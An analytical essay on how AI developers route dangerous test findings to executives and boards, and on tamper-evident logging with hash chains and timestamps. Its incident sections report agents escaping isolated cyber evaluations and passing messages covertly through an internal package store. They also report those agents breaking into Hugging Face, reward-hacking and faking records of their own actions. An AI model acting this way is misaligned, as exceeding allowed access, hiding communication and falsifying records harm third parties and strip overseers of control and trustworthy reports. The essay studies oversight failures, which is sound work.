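Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests to show when a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. Under the February 2025 version, a model that set off a warning needed a response plan, and one or more of the company's internal safety and compliance councils had to approve it. Google DeepMind has since updated the framework, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives, and recommended appointing an executive risk officer.

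A list of councils is better than no list, but the date of receipt is harder to determine for a council than for an individual. A finding may reach a council's secretary two weeks before the members meet to discuss it. If three councils are involved, there may be three dates, none of which shows when a particular person received the finding.

Meta's February 2025 framework let "a leadership team" approve a release, ask for more tests or require further protections. xAI's August 2025 framework described plans to designate "risk owners" for particular dangers. Naming one owner for each danger is a good idea, partly because it would make it easy to record when a finding was received. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached safety threshold to a decision about release, so an owner could receive a finding promptly without it affecting the release.

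### Four questions for each route

The table summarises the public documents. It covers the 2025 versions described above for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and combines Anthropic's 2025 rules on decisions with the Risk Reports introduced in 2026.

| Route | Who receives the finding | Is there a deadline? | Is receipt recorded? | Is any date published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, test before release | Safety Advisory Group, then the chief executive or a designee | None stated | Reports to the group are documented; the chief executive's receipt is not mentioned | None stated for the internal steps |
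| OpenAI, monitoring alert | Security and research staff | 30 minutes to notify, 30 more to rule out a false alarm | Not stated | None stated |
| OpenAI, case flagged by staff | Senior safety and alignment leaders | Six or 12 business days to publish; none for complex cases | Not stated | Date of the behaviour, in some cases |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and the Trust | Board and Trust before the company goes ahead; no number of days | Not stated | Date of each Risk Report |
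| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | None stated | Not stated | None stated |
| Meta | A leadership team | None stated | Not stated | None stated |
| xAI | Planned risk owners | None stated | Not stated | None stated |

OpenAI has the most rows in the table partly because it published so many documents after the Hugging Face intrusion. A company that has published fewer may have internal rules that are as good or better. Even so, the only deadlines measured in minutes apply to responders. Any developer in the table could add a deadline for telling executives without revealing a trade secret.

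### What outside graders found

The *AI Safety Index* is the broadest outside comparison of these companies. Its summer 2026 edition, published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The Future of Life Institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

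| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |

Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth covers the company's structure and mission. Anthropic's B is therefore some evidence that its staff can raise concerns, but hardly any evidence that its chief executive hears about a bad test result quickly.

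xAI did not return the survey, so its F may partly reflect what graders could not see. The institute also campaigns for stronger control of AI, and it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means broad agreement or a sharp split. The evidence stops before the Hugging Face intrusion, so OpenAI's grade takes no account of either the intrusion or the protocol that followed.

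The written recommendations are more useful than the grades. The most relevant one for OpenAI is to remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. On its own, this might change less than it appears to, because leadership would still choose the group's members every year. It would also give the final say to people who do not control the company's money or staff. A smaller step would be to require leadership to put any override in writing, with a date and reasons, and send a copy to the board's committee. An executive could not then claim never to have seen the recommendation, and the committee would learn about the disagreement without having to ask.

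The institute recommended that Meta strengthen its protection for whistleblowers. It rated Meta's written policy reasonably well, but found that the company undermined the policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. Researchers who have seen a colleague get into trouble for speaking are less likely to use a reporting channel, even a well-designed one.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

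All of these routes depend on a company's own staff to report findings and keep the records. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan for slowing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed it. The first step is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

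An outside evaluator embedded in the company could see a worrying result at about the same time as the company's researchers and keep a dated copy that the company cannot change. But the evaluator would still need executives to confirm that they had received the result.

Allowing the evaluator to send serious findings to a named executive and a board committee at the same time would make it harder for one senior employee to play them down. The evaluator would also need permission to contact a regulator if neither replied. A company that can end the evaluator's contract or veto publication keeps a good deal of control over what outsiders learn.

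On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, but nobody can enforce it in court.

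A board committee would give companies a fixed place to send findings if they don't already have one. OpenAI already has such a committee, so the accord would change little there unless the committee began to receive serious findings without asking for them. The auditor could add more if it had access to the test results and the executives' messages. It could then pick twenty serious findings from the past year and measure how long each took to reach someone with the power to act. An auditor who only checked that the company had a written escalation policy would learn almost nothing about those delays.

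## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about who knew and when

Outsiders can attempt a rough version of such an audit for the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter blog post about it on 26 August 2026. Together they contain enough dates to trace what some OpenAI staff knew from May to July, but they include little about when the company's executives and directors knew anything. Even fewer dates are public for the year's other AI incidents.

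### Late May and June

The trouble began in training runs and later spread to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs such work on isolated computers, and it had given many of the agents no internet access and no way to contact one another. But they could still reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and agents began exchanging messages by leaving files there for others to find.

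According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent wrote the first file to the store on 20 April, and the first message followed on 12 May. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents going online without permission.

Late May is therefore the earliest publicly known date on which someone at OpenAI noticed the behaviour, but nobody may have recognised then that it mattered. OpenAI wrote that the team observed "an agent" on the board, so the team could have taken the odd files it left for a quirk of a single training run. Failing to see that the internet access mattered would be harder to excuse, because the barrier meant to keep agents offline had plainly failed. OpenAI's account of May leaves out who was on the team and whom they told.

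The company had a second chance a month later, when a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about unusual traffic inside the research network. Responders traced the traffic to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Their advice is easier to understand without hindsight. Agents in ExploitGym have to attack computers, so traffic that looks like an attack is normal during a run, and the traffic behind this alert was inside OpenAI's own network. But OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards for this test because it assumed the agents were isolated, and the responders had just found evidence that they were not.

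It is also unclear whom the on-call staff advised. If they advised a manager, someone with more authority may have heard about the message board by the end of June, but the news went no further. If they advised only the researchers running the evaluation, the news may never have reached anyone more senior. OpenAI gives the date of the alert but not of the responders' conclusion, which could have come hours or days later.

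### The July response

Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down. The next day, responders found signs that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of it, and they opened a security incident. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The technical report and the blog post state in almost the same words that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to" the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Yet responders had identified the board after the alert of 27 June, nine days before the rebuild.

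The phrase "not apparent" fits more than one kind of failure. Perhaps nobody told these leaders what the responders had worked out in June, or perhaps somebody did, but in a ticket they never opened or a summary that left out the board.

These leaders were not necessarily top executives. The description could fit anyone from a manager of the on-call rota to the chief information security officer, so it doesn't establish what OpenAI's chief executive or president knew on 6 July.

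The response team didn't know about the message board, so they treated the incident as a break-in to a piece of software. They closed the route to administrator access and rebuilt the software, which happened to wipe the board but did nothing to stop the agents from building another. The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July (the afternoon of 7 July in San Francisco), and about 16 hours later they had a new board. A leader who knew that agents had been trading messages since May would have had a good reason to keep the evaluations switched off.

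Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. The research group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It did not yet know who was responsible but suspected a major AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, according to SFist's *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had reached its data.

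OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in on its own systems, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely connection that day and told the public on 21 July.

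All three alerts came on weekends: Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July (the day after Independence Day) and Sunday 19 July. The on-call staff may have had fewer specialists to ask than on a weekday, though this is a guess based on the dates.

### Forty-one days and fifty-five days

The date of the team's observation is approximate, so any lag counted from it is too. The leaders of the response still did not know about the board on 6 July, so their lag, counted from 26 May, was longer than 41 days. It was probably no longer than 55 days, because by 20 July responders were disabling 311 parts of Artifactory that agents had used for messages.

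The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI connected its agents with it nine days later. That was 55 days after the team's observation, which was the first sign anyone noticed that the agents' isolation had failed. Most of those 55 days passed before the break-in began.

OpenAI had 46 days after the team's observation, and 14 days after the June alert, to prevent the break-in. In its blog post, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring software it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been useful, but employees had noticed the problem weeks before that. Earlier alarms will not help much if they can again reach only the people who first see them.

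An earlier response might still have failed. Repairing the first flaws the agents used would not have been enough, because they got out in July through a different one. Pausing the runs in May or June would have had a better chance, partly because OpenAI was training the model that drove the intrusion during the weeks when the message board and the internet were open to it. The company found that elaborate cheating became more common over one of the training runs behind that model, and that training then reinforced it. A pause could have changed the model's behavior as well as its access, but nobody can now test this.

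### When executives and directors heard

OpenAI's technical report ends with a table of key events from 20 April to 20 July, timed to the minute. It shows that a program the agents had installed on Hugging Face first responded to them at 20:53 UTC on 26 May. The table has no entry for when anyone told an executive or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It also omits the team's observation in May and the alert of 27 June, which appear only in the report's text.

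OpenAI calls these "technical events", so a briefing for directors would not be among them. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI writes that teams "reported regularly" to executive leadership once the company had identified the scope of the activity, but it does not give the date they first did so. It also names the Safety and Security Committee as a source of independent oversight, again without a date.

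Other evidence at least shows the latest date by which a leader must have known. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly acknowledged the incident on 21 July, so he knew by then. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that he told a New York Times conference months later that he had learned the scale of the incident when a member of the security team messaged him that they had seen nothing like it in their career.

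That message presumably still exists and has a timestamp. It would be the best available evidence of when Altman understood how serious the incident was, although he may have heard an earlier, vaguer account from somebody else. His recollection does not establish whether he already knew about the compromise of Artifactory on 5 July, or about anything the staff noticed before that.

OpenAI posted on 25 July that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and the committee, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Shah (2026) reported in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that a spokesperson described the committee's role as "oversight". The directors were therefore told by 25 July at the latest, but they may have heard on 20 July or earlier.

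These dates suggest that news travelled quickly among OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and its chief executive made a public statement about it the next day. The long delay seems to have been in getting word from the staff who noticed the agents' behaviour to the leaders who ran the July response. However, the published dates cannot rule out that an executive heard about the signs in May or June and let the work continue, which would make this conclusion wrong.

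The dates of the later decisions are clearer, but it is still unclear who made them. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the model responsible on 25 July. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still running. An executive who received the first report promptly would still have been misinformed about the shutdown for six days.

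According to MeriTalk, METR found successfully faked records of agents' actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although METR considered the faking small in scale. Such records could make it unclear when an agent did something, but they would not affect executives' emails, which METR did not investigate. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour.

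Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, called the stated reason a pretext. Investigators who want to ask the two what the internal records contained now have to contact them outside OpenAI.

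### "Could" and "should"

OpenAI published two slightly different judgements of its own delay on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that the same signals "should have" done so.

Saying that OpenAI "should" have responded earlier comes close to admitting a mistake, because it means the company had enough information to justify a response, while "could" means only that an earlier response was possible. Metz and Stone quoted the milder version in their news report, and so did Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Readers who saw only the coverage might have thought OpenAI was less critical of itself than it was.

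The two documents may differ simply because different people drafted them. The blog post is probably the better guide to the company's view, because OpenAI also wrote there that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. OpenAI does not identify who should have responded in either version. An employee who saw the behaviour in May could have reported it, but only someone with authority over the runs could have stopped them.

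California has judged OpenAI much more harshly. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued the company, accusing it of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safeguards, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays an NBC News report. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. Altman has said that the company disagrees with the state's account.

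The observation in late May would help the state argue that OpenAI knew the environment was flawed, since courts usually attribute what employees learn at work to their company. It is weaker evidence of what any particular executive knew. The complaint also claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, and that it had made 27 of them public. If so, more than 50 incidents have no public dates.

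### Warnings that came before the findings

Executives can hear about a danger before there is any finding to report. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about poor monitoring of new models "months before" the models went rogue, according to a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next. The journalists had seen the messages but did not publish their dates or name the recipients.

If "months before" means at least two months before the break-in of 11 July, top executives had the warning about monitoring by about 11 May, the day before the first message appeared on the agents' board. The phrase is too vague for that date to be reliable, but it is quite possible that the warning reached them before any agent had done what the employees feared.

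Such a warning would show that the executives knew of a weakness in the company's testing, but not that they knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI later acknowledged that the software it uses to monitor models' reasoning had not been running on the evaluations involved in the intrusion. The employees said that executives added no security measures after the emails.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company took any security reports or concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising safety issues. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster". He did not directly address the emails in his published comments. Without the full exchange, it is hard to know whether the executives dismissed the concern or wrongly judged that the existing protections would be enough for a few more weeks.

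Other warnings went back years and also reached the board. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a reprint of a Reuters report from November 2026, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and directors, in some cases before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

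These warnings mostly concerned outsiders stealing the company's secrets. For example, anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. The warnings are therefore poor evidence that the board foresaw agents attacking another company. They also rest on anonymous recollections of conversations up to four years old, whose dates are not public. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working.

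One of Reuters' sources said an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August. Infobae reported the same proportion and called the move an immediate response to the Hugging Face incident. If both reports describe the same decision, it came at least 11 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident.

Outsiders who warned OpenAI also had trouble reaching the right people. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit group of security researchers, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. The report languished in OpenAI's official reporting programme until one of the researchers contacted friends at the company and the chief information security officer directly. The right engineers then received it, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. A log with a single date for "report received" would show that OpenAI had the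 information from the first day, but not how long it took to reach anyone who could fix the flaw.

### A German wiki and a Medicare portal

In two other OpenAI cases, the agents' activity reached websites outside the company. In one, agents used the German wiki as a message board. Wikis usually keep a timed history of every edit, so outsiders may be able to date the agents' edits without OpenAI's help. The history would not show when an employee first noticed the edits or told a manager. OpenAI must have known of the case by 16 September, when it published the disclosure framework it had promised in response.

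The other case involved a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The event happened on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

The day in August when OpenAI learned of the event is missing, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from noticing late and how much from reporting late. If OpenAI learned of the event on 1 August, it took 44 days to notice and another 40 to notify the government. If it learned on 31 August, it took 74 days to notice and another 10 to notify the government. A regulator would probably see an important difference between a company that waits ten days to be sure of its facts and one that waits nearly six weeks.

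Either figure is much longer than the delay in telling Hugging Face, which OpenAI notified on the day it made the connection. It was easier to act quickly in that case because Hugging Face had already announced a break-in and could help confirm the match. The Medicare event also took place 23 days after the team at OpenAI had noticed agents going online without permission. It might have happened anyway, but the harm from a stalled finding can extend beyond the incident that eventually draws attention to it.

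### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Google, Meta and Anthropic found out late, as OpenAI did. All three have disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge, according to the article in DT Next. In these cases, anyone asking when a company's leaders found out first has to establish when the company itself noticed.

Anthropic's case has the most dates. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found three similar incidents, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* in the newsletter Digital Spirits. It disclosed them on 30 July, nine days after the announcement. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests dated back to April. If the earliest breach also happened in April, the public learned of it between 91 and 120 days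 later.

Anthropic deserves some credit for searching old records that a company preferring not to know could have left alone, and for publishing what it found within days. But the evidence had apparently been in its records for weeks or months, and Anthropic searched for it only after a competitor's accident. A complete account would also give the date the reviewers recognised the first breach and the date they told Anthropic's leaders. The time between those dates was probably short, since the two companies' announcements were only nine days apart.

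Much less is public about the other two. Meta had disclosed its case by 26 August, when Axios mentioned it, and Google had disclosed its own by about the start of October. Neither Axios nor DT Next dates the breaches or names anyone who knew of them. Comparing these companies with OpenAI on speed would be unfair to OpenAI, because it has published enough for outsiders to measure its delays.

### The lags that public dates allow

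In the table, "at least" means the later event had not happened by the last date available, and "at most" means it may have happened sooner.

| Case | From | To | Days | Date still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Staff notice the board and internet access, about 26 May | Leaders of the July response learn of the board, after 6 July | At least 41 | The day they learned |
| Hugging Face | Monitoring alert, 27 June | Leaders of the July response learn of the board, after 6 July | At least 9 | Whom the on-call staff advised, and when |
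| Hugging Face | Staff notice the board and internet access, about 26 May | Break-in begins, 11 July | About 46 | Any escalation in between |
| Hugging Face | Staff notice the board and internet access, about 26 May | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, 20 July | About 55 | The exact day in May |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, 20 July | The chief executive knows, by 21 July | At most 1 | The time of the message to him |
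| Hugging Face | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, 20 July | The board's committee knows, by 25 July | At most 5 | The first briefing |
| Medicare portal | Event, 18 June | OpenAI learns of it, August | 44 to 74 | The day in August |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI learns of it, August | OpenAI tells the government, 10 September | 10 to 40 | The day in August |
| Emailed warnings | Executives receive the emails | Break-in begins, 11 July | "Months" | The dates on the emails |
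| German wiki | Agents' first edits | OpenAI knows, by 16 September | Unknown | First edit and first detection |
| Anthropic | Earliest test, April | Public disclosure, 30 July | 91 to 120 | Discovery, and receipt by leaders |
| Meta | Breach | Public disclosure, by 26 August | Unknown | Every internal date |
| Google | Breach | Public disclosure, by about 1 October | Unknown | Every internal date |

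## What an entry should contain and how its date can be proved

The public still does not know whom OpenAI's on-call staff advised after the alert of 27 June, or when. One dated log entry could have settled both questions. A company also has to be able to prove when it wrote the entry, because it may have good reasons to prefer another date once a dispute begins.

### The fields

Each entry needs a fixed identifier, so that emails, tickets and meeting minutes can all refer to the same finding. Without one, "the cyber result" could mean any of several tests.

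An entry should give the finding in its author's words. Managers tend to shorten a finding as they pass it on, and nobody can tell how much they softened it unless the original still exists. The entry should also identify the versions of the model and the test, since both change often during development.

Confidence and severity belong in separate fields. A researcher may doubt that a model can break into networks but be certain that it would matter if it could, and a single rating of "medium" would hide both opinions. A log that kept the testers' own rating beside the entered one would also have exposed the data-entry mistake at First American.

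The remaining fields are the sender, a named recipient, the time sent, the time acknowledged, the decision with its reasons, and any corrections. These fields cover escalation, receipt and decision, and staff can add the rest of the seven dates as they learn them. Times should be in UTC, so that staff in different time zones record the same date for an event.

The following invented entry records a test of whether a new model can break into a simulated company network.

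| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | F-0147 |
| Finding | "The new model broke into the simulated network in 7 of 20 runs. The model we sell now did so in 1 of 20." |
| Evidence | Logs of all 40 runs, 29 and 30 October 2026; new model, version 12; network test, version 3.1 |
| Confidence | Moderate: a large difference, but few runs |
| Severity | High |
| Sender | Dana Ruiz, evaluation researcher |
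| Recipient | Helen Marsh, chief executive |
| Sent | 2 November, 16:10 UTC |
| Acknowledged | 9 November, 09:25 UTC: "I have read F-0147. Seven break-ins in 20 runs." |
| Decision | 11 November, 15:00 UTC: "The new model breaks into networks far more often than the one we sell. I am delaying its release by 30 days so that we can repeat the test and strengthen the safeguards." |
| Correction | 13 November, 10:40 UTC, Ruiz: "In one of the seven runs the model used a password we had left in the test files by mistake. The result is 6 of 20. Severity stays high, confidence falls to low." |

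Ruiz adds her correction at the end and leaves the original figure in place. If she had overwritten it, a later reader would think that Marsh delayed the release over six break-ins, although the report she acted on described seven. A leader's decision should be judged by the figures the leader had at the time.

### Sent, delivered, opened and understood

Suppose the company's mail system also shows that Ruiz's message reached Marsh's inbox at 16:11 on 2 November, and that someone opened it on Marsh's phone at 07:50 the next morning. A shareholder's lawyer would argue that Marsh knew on 3 November. Marsh might answer that she glanced at the message in a taxi and took it for a routine test report, or that her assistant opened it.

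The time sent shows that Ruiz reported the finding, and delivery shows that the message reached an account Marsh uses. The opening record shows that a device displayed the message, but not who was looking. No software can record when Marsh understood that the new model was much better at breaking into networks.

A signed acknowledgement narrows the gap because the recipient has to do something deliberate. The American rules for drug and device makers' electronic records, usually called Part 11, are a useful model. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires controls that ensure signers cannot easily disown what they signed, and written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures. Part 11 also requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval (Code of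 Federal Regulations, 2003). The meaning is important for a safety log because someone can receive a finding without reviewing it.

A decision that restates the finding is even better evidence. Marsh's decision of 11 November includes the comparison with the current model and a reason for the delay, so she would find it hard to claim later that she thought the message was routine. Restating also catches errors early, which is why pilots repeat a controller's instructions aloud. If Marsh had written that the model passed its hacking test, Ruiz could have corrected her that afternoon.

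Both methods can fail. An assistant can draft the restatement, and an executive in a hurry may sign without reading carefully. An executive who would rather not know about a finding can also leave the acknowledgement unsigned. The log should then show "not acknowledged" and the date of each reminder, and the finding should go to a deputy after a fixed time. If the log shows that someone opened a message on 3 November and nobody acknowledged it for six days, an investigator can at least ask why.

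### Hashes and chains

These times prove little if the company can edit them unnoticed. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes how inventors traditionally solved a similar problem, proving the dates of their ideas. The inventor writes daily entries in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, leaves no page blank, and has a notary or manager sign it regularly. This method relies on tampering leaving marks on the paper, but anyone can change a digital file without leaving any.

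Their digital replacement depends on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The function is easy to compute, but finding two different documents with the same hash is too hard to do in practice. A tiny change to the document produces a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a widely used function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

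A hash chain links the entries of a log by including each hash in the calculation of the next:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *t*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, *m*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, *t*ᵢ is its time, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it. The sign ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value, *h*₀.

Readers can check a toy version with a calculator. Let H be the remainder after dividing by 997, and let *h*₀ be 123. The log has three entries: the finding on 2 November (7 break-ins), the acknowledgement on 9 November (which repeats the 7) and the decision on 11 November (a delay of 30 days). For the first entry, joining 123 (*h*₀), 02 (the day) and 07 (the number of break-ins) gives 1,230,207, which leaves a remainder of 906.

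In December, someone at the company wants to hide Marsh's week of silence and changes the date of the acknowledgement to 3 November.

| Entry | Original digits | Original hash | Digits after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | 123 02 07 | 906 | 123 02 07 | 906 |
| 2. Acknowledgement | 906 09 07 | 171 | 906 03 07 | 568 |
| 3. Decision | 171 11 30 | 278 | 568 11 30 | 224 |

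If the forger changes only the date, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 568, but the log has 171. Replacing 171 with 568 moves the mismatch to the third entry, where the calculation now gives 224 and the log has 278. If the forger replaces that too, all the hashes in the log match the calculations. But the last hash is now 224, so anyone who received 278 in November can see that the company has rewritten the log.

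A forger could easily defeat the toy function by finding other digits that leave a remainder of 278. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so finding a match by trial and error is hopeless.

The company also has to use a fixed format for its entries. If it joined the day and message numbers without fixed lengths, day 1 with message 130 and day 11 with message 30 would both become 1130 and have the same hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out the opposite problem. Two systems may store the same event slightly differently and get different hashes, which then can't be used to tell whether anyone has changed the record. A written standard for the order of fields, the date format and how to handle attachments prevents both problems.

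### Giving the hash to somebody else

The chain exposes a forger only if someone outside the company's control holds the last hash. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) suggests that a company chain its own records and send the last hash from each period to an outside service. It also proposes printing a daily hash in a newspaper, because libraries keep copies in so many places that nobody could alter them all.

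The usual method today is a trusted timestamp, and *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the standard format. The company sends the document's hash to a time-stamping authority. The authority adds the time from a reliable clock and a unique serial number, signs the result and sends it back as a token. The authority never receives the document, and the token does not name the company. To check the date later, an investigator hashes the document, compares the result with the hash in the token and verifies the authority's signature.

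A dishonest authority could sign a false time for a friend. To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta propose linking the authority's certificates, so that each includes data from the one before. To backdate Marsh's acknowledgement to 3 November, the authority would have to fit the acknowledgement's hash into certificates that other customers had received that day. It could succeed only by preparing a false chain so long that even the most suspicious investigator would stop checking before reaching the end.

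The same paper describes another method, which needs no central authority. The document's hash determines which *k* witnesses from a large pool sign the date. If a fraction *ε* of the pool would lie, a forger has to try about *ε*⁻ᵏ different hashes before one selects only liars. With half the pool dishonest and 80 witnesses, that is 2⁸⁰, or roughly 10²⁴ attempts. But a few regulators and rival laboratories would not make a large enough pool for this method.

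Timestamps can become unreliable with age, because somebody may find a weakness in the hash function. Before that happens, a company can renew a timestamp by getting a new one made with a stronger method. Bayer and colleagues note that the new timestamp must cover both the document and its old certificate, correcting Haber and Stornetta's earlier advice to renew the certificate alone. This is probably a minor worry for a log kept for five years, but warnings can matter for longer than that.

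Companies should routinely send a hash of every entry. As Haber and Stornetta observe, a company that timestamps all its documents as it creates them does so before it knows which ones will incriminate it. One timestamp on a daily list of hashes is enough. The list would also show whether anyone had later destroyed a listed document.

### Checking one entry without seeing the rest

To connect an early entry in a simple chain with the latest hash, an investigator needs every entry in between, and the company may not want to hand over months of safety findings to prove one date. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, covers the whole log.

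Web browsers already rely on such logs. A browser trusts a website partly because a certification authority has issued it a certificate, but a mistaken or dishonest authority can issue one to an impostor. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of these certificates. Anyone can add to the logs, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, so a website's owner can spot a certificate they never asked for. The method would work for any kind of data.

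Their worked example has seven entries. Suppose F-0147 is the fourth and a regulator already holds the root. The company gives the regulator the entry and three hashes: one of the third entry, one of the first two together and one of the last three together. The regulator hashes F-0147, combines the result with the hash of the third entry, then with the hash of the first two, and then with the hash of the last three. If the final hash matches the root, F-0147 was in the log when the regulator received the root. The regulator does not need to read the other six entries. In a log of a million entries, the company would need to supply only 20 hashes.

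A similar calculation shows whether the company has only added entries to its log. The regulator needs four hashes to compare the root from when the log had three entries with the root from when it had seven. The calculation fails if anyone has changed or removed any of the first three entries.

The main weakness is that a log's operator can show different trees to different people. Laurie and colleagues accept that users therefore still have to trust each log. An AI developer could give its outside evaluators one root and California another, and each set of entries would pass every test. The recipients can detect this by comparing the roots they hold, which would take about a minute a day.

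### Storage that keeps the original

Financial regulators started with write-once storage, which keeps a record in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), firms that trade securities had to use it for any records they kept electronically. The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* dates the rule to 1997, when burning a CD was the obvious way to comply.

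In October 2022 the SEC amended the rule, known as Rule 17a-4, to give firms the alternative of using ordinary, editable systems if they can re-create the original of any record that someone modifies or deletes. The system must keep an audit trail that records the date and time of every change and deletion and, where applicable, the identity of the person responsible. Firms had to comply by 3 May 2023.

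The audit trail is a better model for safety findings than write-once storage, because people add to an entry like F-0147 for days as they acknowledge the finding, decide what to do and make corrections. Write-once storage can handle this only by saving each addition as a new record linked to the first.

Rule 17a-4 has a gap that an AI developer should not copy. *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that the rule's audit trail has to cover only the final versions of required records, not drafts. For example, a broker must keep a trail for its daily list of trades but not for each update during the day. Drafts of a safety finding may be the most revealing part of its history, since they would show who changed a rating from "high" to "medium" before the chief executive saw it. A developer could close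 the gap by treating the first version that anyone sends up the management chain as the record.

The rule also requires a designated executive or an outside party to sign a promise to give regulators the records and their audit trails promptly. The executive can appoint up to two officers as stand-ins but remains bound by the promise, according to eCFR. A similar promise at an AI company would make it harder for the company to tell investigators that it couldn't find the log.

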